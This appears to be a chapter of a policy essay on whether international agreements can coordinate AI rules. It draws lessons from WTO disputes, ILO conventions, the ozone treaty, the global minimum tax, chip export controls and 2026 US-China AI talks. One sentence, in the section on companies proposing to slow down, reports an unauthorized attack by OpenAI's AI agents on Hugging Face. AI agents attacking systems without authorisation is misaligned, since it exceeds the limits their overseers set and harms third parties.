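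EU rules on testing and documentation are therefore more likely to spread than rules requiring human decisions. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung, 2022) similarly predicts that only parts of the EU's AI rules will spread. But when companies can easily divide their markets, a government can also keep a local rule more easily. A lender that can separate its European and American customers can apply a European rule only to the Europeans, so it has less reason to leave.

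### What trade law allows

WTO rules generally forbid members from treating foreign products worse than similar domestic ones, or one member's products worse than another's. The rules make exceptions for measures that protect public morals, health or natural resources, among other things, as long as a government doesn't apply them in an arbitrary or unjustifiably discriminatory way. In three disputes, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the purpose of each measure but objected to how the government had carried it out.

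*US–Shrimp* (1998) concerned an American ban on shrimp from countries that did not require their fishing boats to protect sea turtles. The Appellate Body accepted that the United States could restrict imports based on how the shrimp were caught abroad, but it ruled against the way the ban was applied. American officials had demanded essentially the same programme as their own, and had rejected shrimp from boats that used the right nets if the country was not certified. They had also negotiated seriously with Latin American and Caribbean countries but not with the Asian countries that complained. The United States then began accepting programmes of comparable effectiveness and offered to negotiate, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised measure.

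In *EC–Seal Products* (2014), Canada and Norway challenged an EU ban on products from seal hunts, which many Europeans considered cruel. The Appellate Body agreed that the ban protected public morals. But it objected to an exception for Inuit hunts, because the exception in practice benefited Greenland much more than Canada's Inuit and was vague enough to let in products from some commercial hunts. The EU rewrote the exceptions and kept the ban.

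*US–Gambling* (2005) is the closest case to AI because it involved a service sold over the internet. Antigua and Barbuda complained that American laws kept out its online betting companies. The United States had promised to open this market, and the Appellate Body treated a complete ban as a quota of zero. It accepted that the laws protected public morals and public order, but found that the United States had not shown that it applied them equally to American companies taking remote bets on horse races. The United States did not comply, and in 2007 arbitrators allowed Antigua to suspend obligations to the United States worth up to $21 million a year, including those on intellectual property.

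A country could probably defend a rule requiring human decisions in insurance on grounds of public morals or privacy, if the rule applied equally to domestic and foreign insurers. It would weaken its case by exempting small local insurers, requiring every adjuster to live in the country, or rejecting foreign safeguards that worked equally well. No WTO panel has ruled on such a measure. The EU evidently designed CBAM with these principles in mind, since it credits foreign carbon prices and phases in the charge only as European producers lose their free allowances. Russia still brought a WTO complaint against CBAM in May 2025.

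A WTO panel ruling may not settle much, because the Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, when the United States' refusal to approve new members left it without enough judges. The EU, China and others use a substitute arrangement, but governments that have not joined it, including the United States, can still appeal a panel ruling to a body with no judges.

### Size, retaliation and what stays abroad

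A market-access condition works best for a large market. Suppose a condition requires a separate version of a service, which costs €10 million a year to offer. A company that makes €500 million a year in profit in the EU will comply. In a country of 5 million people, the same profit per person comes to less than €6 million, so the company will leave. Residents may then lose a service they wanted. Small countries can avoid this by copying a larger neighbour's rule, so that companies can offer a version they already have.

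Other countries can also retaliate, whether or not the measure is lawful. India and South Africa have repeatedly objected to the EU charging its carbon price on their exports, according to the Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU’s Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026). In a joint statement with the United States in August 2025, the European Commission promised to work on making CBAM more flexible because of American concerns about small businesses. Concessions to one partner can spread to others. India failed to win an exemption in its trade agreement with the EU, but Indian officials quoted in SteelOrbis' *No CBAM exemption for Indian steel exports to EU under FTA* (2026) say any flexibility given to another country would automatically apply to India.

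A charge on imports also does not help exporters. A German steelmaker selling to Brazil pays for its emissions, but its competitors there may not. EU steel exports fell by 20% in the first half of 2026, though SteelOrbis links this to trade tensions, not carbon costs. According to EY (2025), the Commission has proposed a temporary fund for producers at risk, funded by a quarter of member states' certificate revenue.

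A claims contractor with foreign clients would be in the same position as the steelmaker. The government could exempt work for export, letting the contractor automate claims from abroad while people decided residents' claims. That would save the business, but the country would be exporting a kind of decision it forbids at home.

Most AI use never crosses a border. A market-access condition can change how a foreign insurer treats customers in the country that sets the condition, but not how it treats customers at home. The condition also has no effect on a foreign government that lets software decide welfare claims or choose military targets.

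## The International Labour Organization's record

A government that fears its rivals will undercut a rule can ask them to adopt the same one. The International Labour Organization (ILO), now a United Nations agency with 187 member states, has brought governments together to agree on common rules for working conditions since 1919. The *Constitution of the International Labour Organisation* explains in its preamble that a country's failure to adopt humane working conditions is "an obstacle in the way of other nations" that want to improve theirs.

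Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi trace the idea to the French statesman Jacques Necker, who set it out in 1788. Necker observed that a country that abolished Sunday rest would gain an advantage only until its rivals did the same.

### A ban on poisonous matches

The first successes came before the ILO existed. White phosphorus made matches easy to strike, but its fumes destroyed match workers' jawbones. In September 1906, seven countries signed a convention in Bern that banned making, importing or selling matches containing it. The entry *Convention prohibiting the use of white (yellow) phosphorus* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, lists the signatories as Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Switzerland. Several had already banned white phosphorus on their own, Denmark as early as 1874.

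A 1905 draft would have delayed the ban until Japan, a major exporter of cheap matches, had joined. The final text dropped that condition, and the convention took effect for most of its signatories in January 1912. Japan joined only in 1921, so keeping the condition would have delayed the ban by at least nine years.

Britain told its delegates not to sign. When a member of parliament asked why, the home secretary said the reasons were too long to give in an answer, according to the parliamentary record (Hansard, 1906). Britain joined anyway in December 1908, 13 years before Japan. The United States never joined, but in 1912 Congress passed a tax so high that American companies stopped making the matches.

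The ban was cheap to obey because a safer chemical, phosphorus sesquisulfide, worked nearly as well. Bryant & May, a leading British match company, bought patent rights to it in 1900, according to the *Chronology of the global match industry*. Inspectors could also test a match for white phosphorus wherever the match was made. The convention covered imports, so foreign companies that kept using white phosphorus lost their customers in the countries that had joined and could not undercut law-abiding companies there.

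In 1919 the ILO's first conference urged all its members to join the Bern convention. Thirteen more countries did so over the next few years, including China, India and Japan, as the New Zealand Herald's *Phosphorus in Matches* (1924) reported.

### What the ILO can and cannot do

Each member state sends four voting delegates to the ILO's annual conference. Two represent the government, one represents employers and one represents workers. They vote as individuals, so a country's union delegate can support a rule that its government opposes. A convention needs two-thirds of the votes cast to pass, but it binds only the countries that later ratify it. Governments must put each new convention before their legislature or other competent authority, normally within a year, but that body may reject it.

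A country that ratifies a convention has to report regularly on how it applies it. A committee of independent legal experts reads the reports, along with comments from unions and employers, and the conference questions governments about some of the worst cases each year. The ILO can appoint a commission of inquiry if a conference delegate or another country that has ratified the convention files a complaint.

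The 1919 constitution let such a commission recommend economic measures against a government that broke its promises. Amendments adopted in 1946 removed that power. Under what is now Article 33, the ILO's governing body can recommend whatever action it thinks "wise and expedient" if a government ignores a commission's findings.

The ILO first used Article 33 in 2000, against Myanmar. The country had ratified the convention on forced labour in 1955, but its army was making civilians carry supplies and build roads. Worker delegates complained in 1996, and a commission confirmed the abuses in 1998. When the government did not act on the findings, the conference asked governments, employers and unions to review their dealings with Myanmar to ensure that those dealings did not support forced labour.

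Myanmar later accepted an ILO liaison officer and a procedure for victims' complaints. But it also faced Western sanctions, so it is hard to say how much Article 33 contributed. Forced labour increased again after the 2021 military coup, and the conference invoked Article 33 against Myanmar a second time in 2025. The conference had also invoked it against Belarus in 2023 for repressing unions.

The ILO cannot fine a government, block its exports or make it ratify a convention. The last limit matters most for the argument about rivals, because a country that wants to gain from others' restraint can decline to ratify.

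### The eight-hour day

The ILO's first convention, adopted in Washington in 1919, limited work in industry to eight hours a day and 48 a week. It made allowances for poorer competitors, letting India keep a 60-hour week and Japan a 57-hour week in most industries. It also let governments suspend the limit during war or another emergency that endangered national safety.

Greece ratified the convention in 1920 and India in 1921. Austria and Italy ratified it in 1924 and Latvia in 1925, on condition that certain other industrial countries did too. France ratified it in 1927 on condition that Germany and Britain did. Neither did, so France's ratification never took effect. Japan did not ratify it either, nor did the United States, which joined the ILO only in 1934.

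A country in an assurance game wants to restrain itself as long as its rivals do too. Conditional ratification lets it do so with almost no risk, because it isn't bound until the others are. If Britain, France and Germany had each ratified on condition that the other two did, the limit would have taken effect in all three at once. Britain did not ratify even conditionally, so fear of its competitors can't have been its only objection. British governments said the convention's rules on overtime clashed with agreements between unions and employers, especially on the railways.

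France had better grounds to worry about competition, but it still limited working hours. It passed its own eight-hour law in April 1919, before the Washington conference, and kept the law while it waited for Germany and Britain to ratify. By delaying its own ratification, France avoided committing itself to the limit, since a country that ratified could not withdraw for ten years.

Governments did use their freedom to change their minds. Germany introduced an eight-hour day in 1918, but in December 1923, during an economic crisis, it allowed many exceptions, with working days of up to ten hours. Mussolini's government in Italy let employers add a ninth hour in 1926, two years after Italy conditionally ratified the convention. A French minister could reasonably cite either country as a reason for caution.

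Belgium, which traded heavily with all of them, nevertheless ratified without conditions in 1926. It already had an eight-hour law, so ratifying required little immediate change, but the same was true of France. Competition therefore seems to have made some governments reluctant to bind themselves for a decade, but to have had less effect on whether they limited hours. Similarly, a country might on its own require that people rather than AI decide insurance claims, yet refuse to sign a treaty that would prevent it from repealing the rule.

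Shorter hours were also harder to coordinate than safer matches because they could raise the cost of almost everything a factory made, and because a customs officer can't tell from a bolt of cloth how long the weaver worked. A rule requiring humans to make decisions is closer to the eight-hour day than to the match rule in both respects, since human labour may cost much more than software and the finished decision may look the same either way.

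### Whether ratification spreads and whether it helps

Competition can also encourage countries to make commitments. In a 2014 article in *World Politics*, Leonardo Baccini and Mathias Koenig-Archibugi studied the ratification of the ILO's core conventions between 1948 and 2009 and found that each government's decision depended partly on other governments' decisions, including those of countries competing to sell similar exports. The ILO's founders hoped for this, because a government has less to fear from a rule once its rivals have accepted it.

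This pattern can have other causes, however. In 1995 the ILO began a campaign for every member to ratify its core conventions, and many did so within a few years. As in the studies of labour rights, competing countries that respond to the same outside influence can appear to be responding to each other, especially if the campaign worked better on some groups of similar countries than on others.

Ratification also doesn't guarantee that workers are better off. In *The Impact of ILO Conventions on Worker Rights: Are Empty Promises Worse than No Promises?* (2017), Dursun Peksen and Robert Blanton found that ratification was associated with worse respect for workers' rights. They suggested that governments may ratify to improve their reputations without intending to comply.

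Signing a convention probably doesn't often cause a government to treat workers worse. A government may be more likely to ratify when unions or foreign critics are already complaining about how it treats workers, in which case the abuses lead to the ratification. To tell whether ratification causes abuses or abuses cause ratification, researchers need something that makes a country more likely to ratify but affects its workers only through ratification, which is hard to find.

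Ratification can also make existing abuses more visible. Suppose a country has 20 serious violations a year and outside observers learn of 8. After it ratifies, violations fall to 18, but unions start sending evidence to the ILO and observers learn of 14. Recorded violations have risen by 75% even though actual violations have fallen. Some data sets on labour rights draw on ILO reports, so this could account for part of the result. The finding is still a good reason not to treat the number of ratifications as a measure of restraint.

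### Trade rewards for better conditions

In the 1990s the United States, France and others wanted the WTO to adopt a social clause, which would have let members restrict imports from countries that violated basic labour standards. Many developing countries saw this as a way to keep out their goods. Trade ministers meeting in Singapore in 1996 endorsed the standards but left them to the ILO, and rejected their use for protectionism. President Clinton raised the possibility of sanctions again in 1999, which angered developing countries and contributed to the failure of that year's WTO meeting in Seattle. As a result, the WTO's trade penalties cannot be used to enforce the ILO's labour standards.

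Some countries have put labour rules into smaller trade agreements, but these rules can be hard to enforce. The United States brought a case against Guatemala under one such agreement and lost in 2017. The panel accepted that Guatemala had failed to enforce its labour law at several workplaces, but found that the United States had not proved a sustained pattern of failures that affected trade between the two countries. If an AI agreement had a similar clause, a complaining country would have to show that its rival had neglected human review and that this neglect had changed who won business.

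The United States had more success with Cambodia by offering a reward. It limited Cambodian clothing imports by quota, and in a textile agreement signed in January 1999, it promised to raise those quotas by up to an extra 14% a year if Cambodia's factories substantially complied with labour law and core international standards.

The bonus went to the country as a whole, so each factory could have saved money by mistreating its workers while benefiting from the good behaviour of the others. Cambodia's government dealt with this by allowing exports to the United States only from factories that accepted ILO monitoring. The ILO, which normally supervises governments, sent inspectors into the factories and published what they found, eventually naming those that failed to fix problems.

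The inspectors recorded progress on matters such as correct pay and overtime, and the industry grew quickly. Progress on union rights was slower. It is hard to know how much the bonus achieved, because every factory exporting to the United States was in the programme, leaving no similar group to compare them with, and because customers were also pressing Western clothing brands to avoid sweatshops.

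The bonus ended with the worldwide quota system in January 2005. The ILO kept monitoring the factories, partly because foreign buyers valued its reports, but Cambodia had lost much of its reason to improve. In 2020 the EU withdrew duty-free access for about a fifth of its imports from Cambodia because of serious violations of political and labour rights. The textile agreement shows that a large importer can induce a competitor to raise its standards, at least while the importer has a trade barrier to lower in return.

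### Software that manages workers

The ILO's latest convention, adopted by its conference on June 12, 2026, deals directly with delegation to automated systems. It covers platform workers, including people who get jobs through ride-hailing and delivery apps and those who label data or moderate content online. Software often decides which jobs these workers see, how much they earn and whether they keep their accounts. The World Bank has estimated that up to 435 million people earn money from platform work.

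The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions. According to Bot Populi, the American and New Zealand governments voted against the convention, and fourteen governments abstained, including those of Australia, Canada, India, Japan and the United Kingdom. If each government's two delegates voted alike, these governments account for four of the eight votes against and 28 of the 36 abstentions. The opposition was small but included several large economies, much as it did with the eight-hour day.

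Most employers' delegates evidently did not oppose the standard on platform work. The Nation's *ILO adopts first global labour standard for gig workers, riders* reports that the head of the International Organisation of Employers welcomed the standard's flexibility and said that it let each country decide who counts as an employee. That decision affects pay, because the text guarantees a minimum wage only to employees, and governments are asked to consider extending it to the self-employed. National Law Review's *ILO Adopts First Global Labor Standard for Platform Work* (2026) nevertheless describes the minimum wage as applying to all platform workers.

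The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) requires platforms to tell workers and their representatives when automated systems monitor them or make decisions about their work. Workers can request a written explanation of significant decisions that harm their working arrangements or access to work. They can also request a review if the system withholds their pay, suspends or deactivates their account, or ends their engagement. Governments must ensure "appropriate human involvement" in both the explanation and the review.

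The convention doesn't define that phrase. De Stefano (2026) argues in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* that a person must be able to examine the facts, hear the worker's side and reverse the decision. Otherwise the software might just repeat its own reasoning. De Stefano, a law professor, discloses that he assisted the workers' side during the negotiations. Bot Populi, which also sympathizes with the workers, warns that governments could read the phrase narrowly and accept people who approve the software's decisions without examining them.

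The record of the negotiations may not settle this, because the employers' and workers' spokespersons agreed on the article on explanations and reviews in private. The convention also requires governments to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information, and a company could cite that requirement to keep its explanations vague.

Even on De Stefano's reading, the convention leaves most delegation to software in place. Software can set a driver's pay and choose who gets each trip, and it can deactivate an account before any person has looked at the case. A driver who gets fewer trips may be entitled to an explanation, but the convention doesn't expressly give her a right to a review. Like Colorado's replacement law, it mostly brings in a person after the software has decided and someone has objected.

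The convention also covers only platforms, so a warehouse operator that uses similar software to rank its own employees has no duties under it. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* points out that automated management also poses risks outside platforms, and considers whether the convention could serve as a benchmark for other employers.

The convention will take effect a year after two countries ratify it, but none appears to have done so yet. In September the government of Mauritius said it favoured ratification but was still checking the convention against national law, according to allAfrica's *Ile Maurice*. Argentina abstained in June and has yet to decide, according to Perfil's *Con participación argentina, la OIT impulsa un convenio para trabajadores en plataformas* (2026). Many other governments may take years to ratify. Only 40 countries have ratified the ILO's domestic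 workers convention in the 15 years since its adoption, ABC Color's *OIT* (2026) reports.

The effect of slow ratification depends on the kind of platform work. A delivery company needs its riders in the city where its customers live, so a country that ratifies alone can protect them without losing the work. A company that hires people to label data can send the same task to almost any country with an internet connection. Under the convention, the law of the country where someone works should "preferably" govern the terms, though national law can provide otherwise. This makes it harder for a platform to avoid a worker's local law by writing another country's law into the contract. But the platform can still recruit in a country that hasn't ratified, which may leave less work for data labellers in a country that has.

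## Agreements between rival states, and what AI would need

A country that stays out of an ILO convention can still trade with the countries that ratified it, whereas some other agreements have made staying out expensive.

Suppose ten countries can each limit something harmful. A country that adopts the limit loses 3 units of benefit, but its limit gives every country, including itself, 1 unit. If all ten adopt it, each gets 10 − 3 = 7. A country that then leaves avoids the loss of 3 and gives up only 1, so it gets 9. Every country has the same reason to leave, and the agreement collapses.

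Now suppose members restrict trade with outsiders. A country outside loses 4 if the other nine are members, and proportionally less if fewer are. Leaving a full agreement now yields 5, while staying yields 7. If only four others have joined, staying out is still better, because the country loses about 1.8 in trade but saves 2. If five others have joined, it loses about 2.2, so joining is better. The restriction turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which countries want to join once enough others have. The economist Scott Barrett made a similar argument about environmental treaties in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003).

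An agreement between rival states is easier to reach if only a few countries are essential to it, since each essential country can hold out for concessions. Members must be able to detect cheating quickly, because a country gains more from cheating the longer it goes unnoticed. They also need a benefit that outsiders can't get, such as access to their markets, and they must be willing to withhold it, which is doubtful if doing so hurts them more than it hurts the outsider.

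### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer. It could take effect only once at least eleven countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so no country was bound until most of the big users had joined. Members could not buy CFCs from countries outside the treaty from 1990, or sell CFCs to them from 1993. They also restricted imports of products containing CFCs. A country outside the treaty could avoid these restrictions by showing that it met the limits.

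Circumstances helped the Montreal Protocol. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they hoped to sell substitutes. The American government expected the limits to prevent enough skin cancers to easily justify their cost. China and India held out until members agreed in 1990 to create a fund for poorer countries' costs, then joined in 1991 and 1992. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified. The fund, the substitutes and the trade restrictions all arrived within a few years, so it is hard to say how much the restrictions contributed.

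Members also considered restricting goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with them. In 1993 they decided that this was not feasible. A border inspector would find little evidence on a circuit board of whether it had been cleaned with CFCs.

Even under the Montreal Protocol, cheating went undetected for years. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced around half of the increase to eastern China, where the authorities then cracked down, and emissions fell. Scientists could detect the cheating because CFCs spread through air that anyone can sample, but AI training leaves no trace like this in the atmosphere.

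### The global minimum tax

In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of multinationals with annual revenue of at least €750 million. Suppose one of these companies earns €100 million in a country that taxes profits at 5%. It pays €5 million there, which is €10 million short of the minimum. That country can collect the difference. If it doesn't, the country where the company is headquartered can, and if neither does, other countries where the company operates can.

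Apart from some exemptions for local staff and buildings, the company pays €15 million in every case. If a low-tax country refused to collect the extra €10 million, other governments would collect it instead. Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax, introduced one of 15% for large multinationals in 2025.

The United States was harder to bring in. President Trump declared in January 2025 that the agreement had no force there, and Republicans in Congress drafted a tax on investors from countries that applied the agreement to American companies. That June, the other G7 governments agreed to exempt American multinationals from the top-up tax on profits earned elsewhere, and Congress dropped its tax. The wider group of countries accepted this "side-by-side" arrangement in January 2026.

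A country can still collect the minimum tax on profits that American multinationals earn there, but it can no longer tax them on profits that another country has left untaxed. These companies also pay the United States' own minimum tax on foreign profits. But that tax averages what they pay across high-tax and low-tax countries, so tax havens could regain some of their appeal. Other governments had been willing to use the penalty against Bermuda, but not against the United States once it threatened to retaliate.

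### Why a modest tariff can be enough

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a more general penalty in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of his club would adopt a minimum carbon price and put the same tariff on all imports from non-members. Unlike the EU's carbon charge, the tariff wouldn't depend on how much carbon was emitted in making each product, because its purpose is to persuade governments to join.

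Suppose joining a climate club would cost a country €3 billion a year, while its own emission cuts would save it €1 billion in climate damage. It gains €2 billion by staying out. But if it sells €100 billion of goods a year to club members and its exporters have to absorb a 3% tariff, it loses €3 billion. A small tariff can outweigh the gain from staying out because it applies to so much trade. Members also collect the tariff revenue, which makes them more willing to impose a tariff than to ban trade.

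In Nordhaus's model of 15 regions, tariffs of a few percent sustained wide participation when the carbon price was about $25 a ton. At $100 a ton, even a 10% tariff did not bring every region in. He also assumed that regions outside the agreement would not retaliate, which the dispute over the minimum tax makes harder to believe.

A tariff might therefore support an agreement on AI rules that put only a small burden on each country. It would do much less to deter a government that expected superintelligence to give it lasting military dominance, because that government might value dominance more than all its trade.

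### Frontier training

An agreement on frontier training would need only a few parties. A handful of companies, nearly all American or Chinese, train the most capable models. These companies depend on even fewer suppliers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips.

Training is also fairly visible. Barnett gives 100,000 chips as the upper end for a frontier model. With cooling and other equipment, that many chips might draw 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. Satellites can photograph the buildings and power lines, and suppliers know who bought the chips.

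Proposals for verifying an agreement usually start with a register of advanced chips, which inspectors would compare with what they find in data centres. Inspectors would then have to establish what the chips have been used for. In the 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of a model during training. The developer would keep a record of the training run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of it to see whether they got the same results. Other proposals would monitor the traffic between chips, because chips usually exchange much more data when training a model than when answering users. Most proposals also rely on whistleblowers and ordinary spying.

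Hidden chips are a serious weakness in verifying an AI agreement. If inspectors could account for 98% of a country's five million chips, the missing 100,000 would be enough for a frontier training run. A government could spread them over ten sites drawing 14 megawatts each, which would look much like ordinary factories or small data centres.

Inspection creates security problems. A developer won't want a rival's inspectors to see its model, and a government won't trust monitoring equipment that its rival designed. Inspectors could work in a sealed facility that both sides had examined, but rival governments have little experience doing this with AI.

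A fixed limit on computing power would also become less effective as methods improve. If the computing needed for a given result fell by two-thirds each year, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would have to drop to about 10²⁵ after two years to be equally strict. Developers also improve models by having them attempt huge numbers of problems and rewarding the successful attempts. To someone monitoring the chips, much of this work looks like serving customers.

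These weaknesses matter less for an agreement to slow down than for one to stop completely. If a secret project would take three years and inspectors had a 40% chance of finding it each year, they would have about a 78% chance of finding it before it was finished. That might deter a government that mainly wanted to avoid being left behind, but not one that expected to win outright.

### Everyday delegation

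Inspectors would learn almost nothing about who decides insurance claims by checking chips. If a model needs 10¹⁵ operations to read and decide a claim, a single server with eight advanced chips, running at a tenth of its maximum speed, could decide about 70,000 claims a day. It would use about as much electricity as four kettles. Nobody could find every such server, and banning them would also stop hospitals and universities from using AI in ways no one objects to.

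Millions of companies, offices and individuals delegate tasks to AI, so an agreement would depend on each government inspecting its own employers. As with labour conventions, a government could ratify the agreement and then neglect to enforce it, and its rivals would find this hard to prove.

Another approach, modeled on the minimum tax, could have other countries charge a company whatever it saved by delegating decisions to AI under laxer rules. The minimum tax works partly because companies already record their profits in each country, but they don't record which decisions they have delegated or how much human judgment went into the rest.

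Countries could still agree on narrower matters, such as recognizing one another's tests of hiring software. A comprehensive treaty is less necessary for these matters because each country can protect its own residents through licences and market-access conditions.

### Restricting a rival's chips

A country can also try to slow its rival so that restraint puts it at less of a disadvantage. Suppose the leader is twelve months ahead. If it develops AI 25% more slowly for two years, its lead shrinks to six months. With a lead of four months, like the one Epoch AI estimated for the best models over open-weight ones, the same slowdown would use up the lead in 16 months. The main argument that export controls on chips support restraint is that a longer lead gives the leader more time to slow down. The leader has to use that time for safety, though, and it could just as easily use it to extend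 its lead.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called chip controls vital in a January 2026 essay, which Semafor summarized in *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*. He argued that democracies had to outpace autocracies while moving carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

Export controls on chips also have gaps. As the United States restricted sales to China in the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the chips but apparently could rent time on them in other countries' data centres.

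In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American export-control agency, tried to close this route. Its rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that provides more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the rule can apply to chips already installed abroad if the data centre starts serving such a customer.

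The limit equals the full power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Running at 40% of their maximum speed, these chips would need more than ten years to perform the 10²⁶ operations at which the proposed FRONTIER Act would begin to apply. The rule therefore lets a Chinese company rent enough computing power to run AI for many customers, but not enough from one data centre to train a frontier model in a useful time. A company could try to rent below the limit in many places, though the rule counts data centres that share work as one.

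The rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had advised that providing computing power as a service fell outside its regulations, and had supported a bill to give it more authority. Enforcement also depends on data centres abroad checking who owns their customers.

The main objection to chip controls is that they make agreement with China harder. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports the controls but argued in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that "an aggressively adversarial framing" is unlikely to lead to good outcomes. The controls also give China no reason to cooperate, because it can't get American chips by slowing its own AI development. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, a country could end the trade restrictions against it by joining the treaty or meeting its limits.

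The United States could offer to relax its chip export controls in return for limits and inspections, but the offer may lose value as Chinese chips improve. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s, the best Nvidia chip they can buy under licence, because China was building its own chip industry. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he thought China was probably many years behind. If he is right, the controls still give the United States something to bargain with.

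### Companies propose to slow down

In September 2026 Amodei went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. He also cited an unauthorized attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Employees made a similar appeal in a letter, "Pacing the Frontier".

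Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give independent evaluators continuing access to check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, with governments involved where necessary. Third, democratic governments would seek cooperation with authoritarian ones. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* notes that he recognized how hard it would be to verify authoritarian governments' compliance.

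The evaluators were the only part of Anthropic's proposal that required no agreement with anyone else, and the company committed to them on its own. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Elon Musk endorsed the proposal but said research was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He suggested that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. That would delay everyday delegation to AI and give trailing competitors less to copy, but companies and governments could still race in private.

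A company can end its own pause at any time, and has a strong reason to if a competitor keeps going. An agreement among companies would weaken that reason. But American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back products, so the companies would probably need the government's approval.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to letting the industry set its own pace, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei may be sincere, but a slowdown that keeps everyone in their current position suits the leader best. Those behind may want something in return for agreeing, as China and India did before they joined the ozone treaty.

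The US and Chinese governments, whose agreement mattered most, reacted badly. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". He also quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. In November Amodei published a second part with principles for legislation and a list of steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily.

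On September 29, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety checks. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

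No one can enforce the US AI accord in court, and it doesn't limit how fast a company develops AI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* says that it specifies neither a common auditor nor a testing method, so a company can choose a lenient auditor or method. The companies met administration officials on December 3 and agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. These deadlines will at least let outsiders see whether the companies keep their promises.

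### What Washington and Beijing agreed

American and Chinese officials held the first AI dialogue of that year's trade negotiations in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Trump and Xi Jinping met later that month, the White House announced a continuing "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about dangerous incidents. The White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would count, or what information the governments would share, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out.

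Before Trump and Xi held their next summit, in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said the dialogue would also cover how to test advanced models and keep human judgment in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The BIS rule on rented chips took effect on the day of the summit, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Bessent's department had directed that rule, according to BIS (2026). The United States was negotiating over AI risks while tightening its legally binding restrictions on China, and it had accepted no binding limit on its own development in return.

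The day after the summit, Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. He described the agreement in two ways, once as covering "any military decisions" made by AI and once as requiring a person only before a "major military operation". A government could follow the narrower version without losing much military capability, because that version probably would not cover a ship's automatic defence against incoming drones.

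VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither version appeared in a written statement after the talks. China's state news agency reported only that Xi wanted the countries to work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by late November neither government had explained how the understanding would work. In 2024, President Biden and Xi had reached a narrower agreement, which the White House put in writing, that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

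Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that current relations allow. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he said China is close enough to the American lead to believe it can catch up. An incident channel requires much less of either government than a slowdown would, because a country can warn its rival about a runaway system without giving up any of its own systems.

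Even a channel for sharing incident reports would depend on domestic law. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, then agree with the other on which ones to share. California already requires large developers to make such reports, but Congress has not passed a federal requirement.
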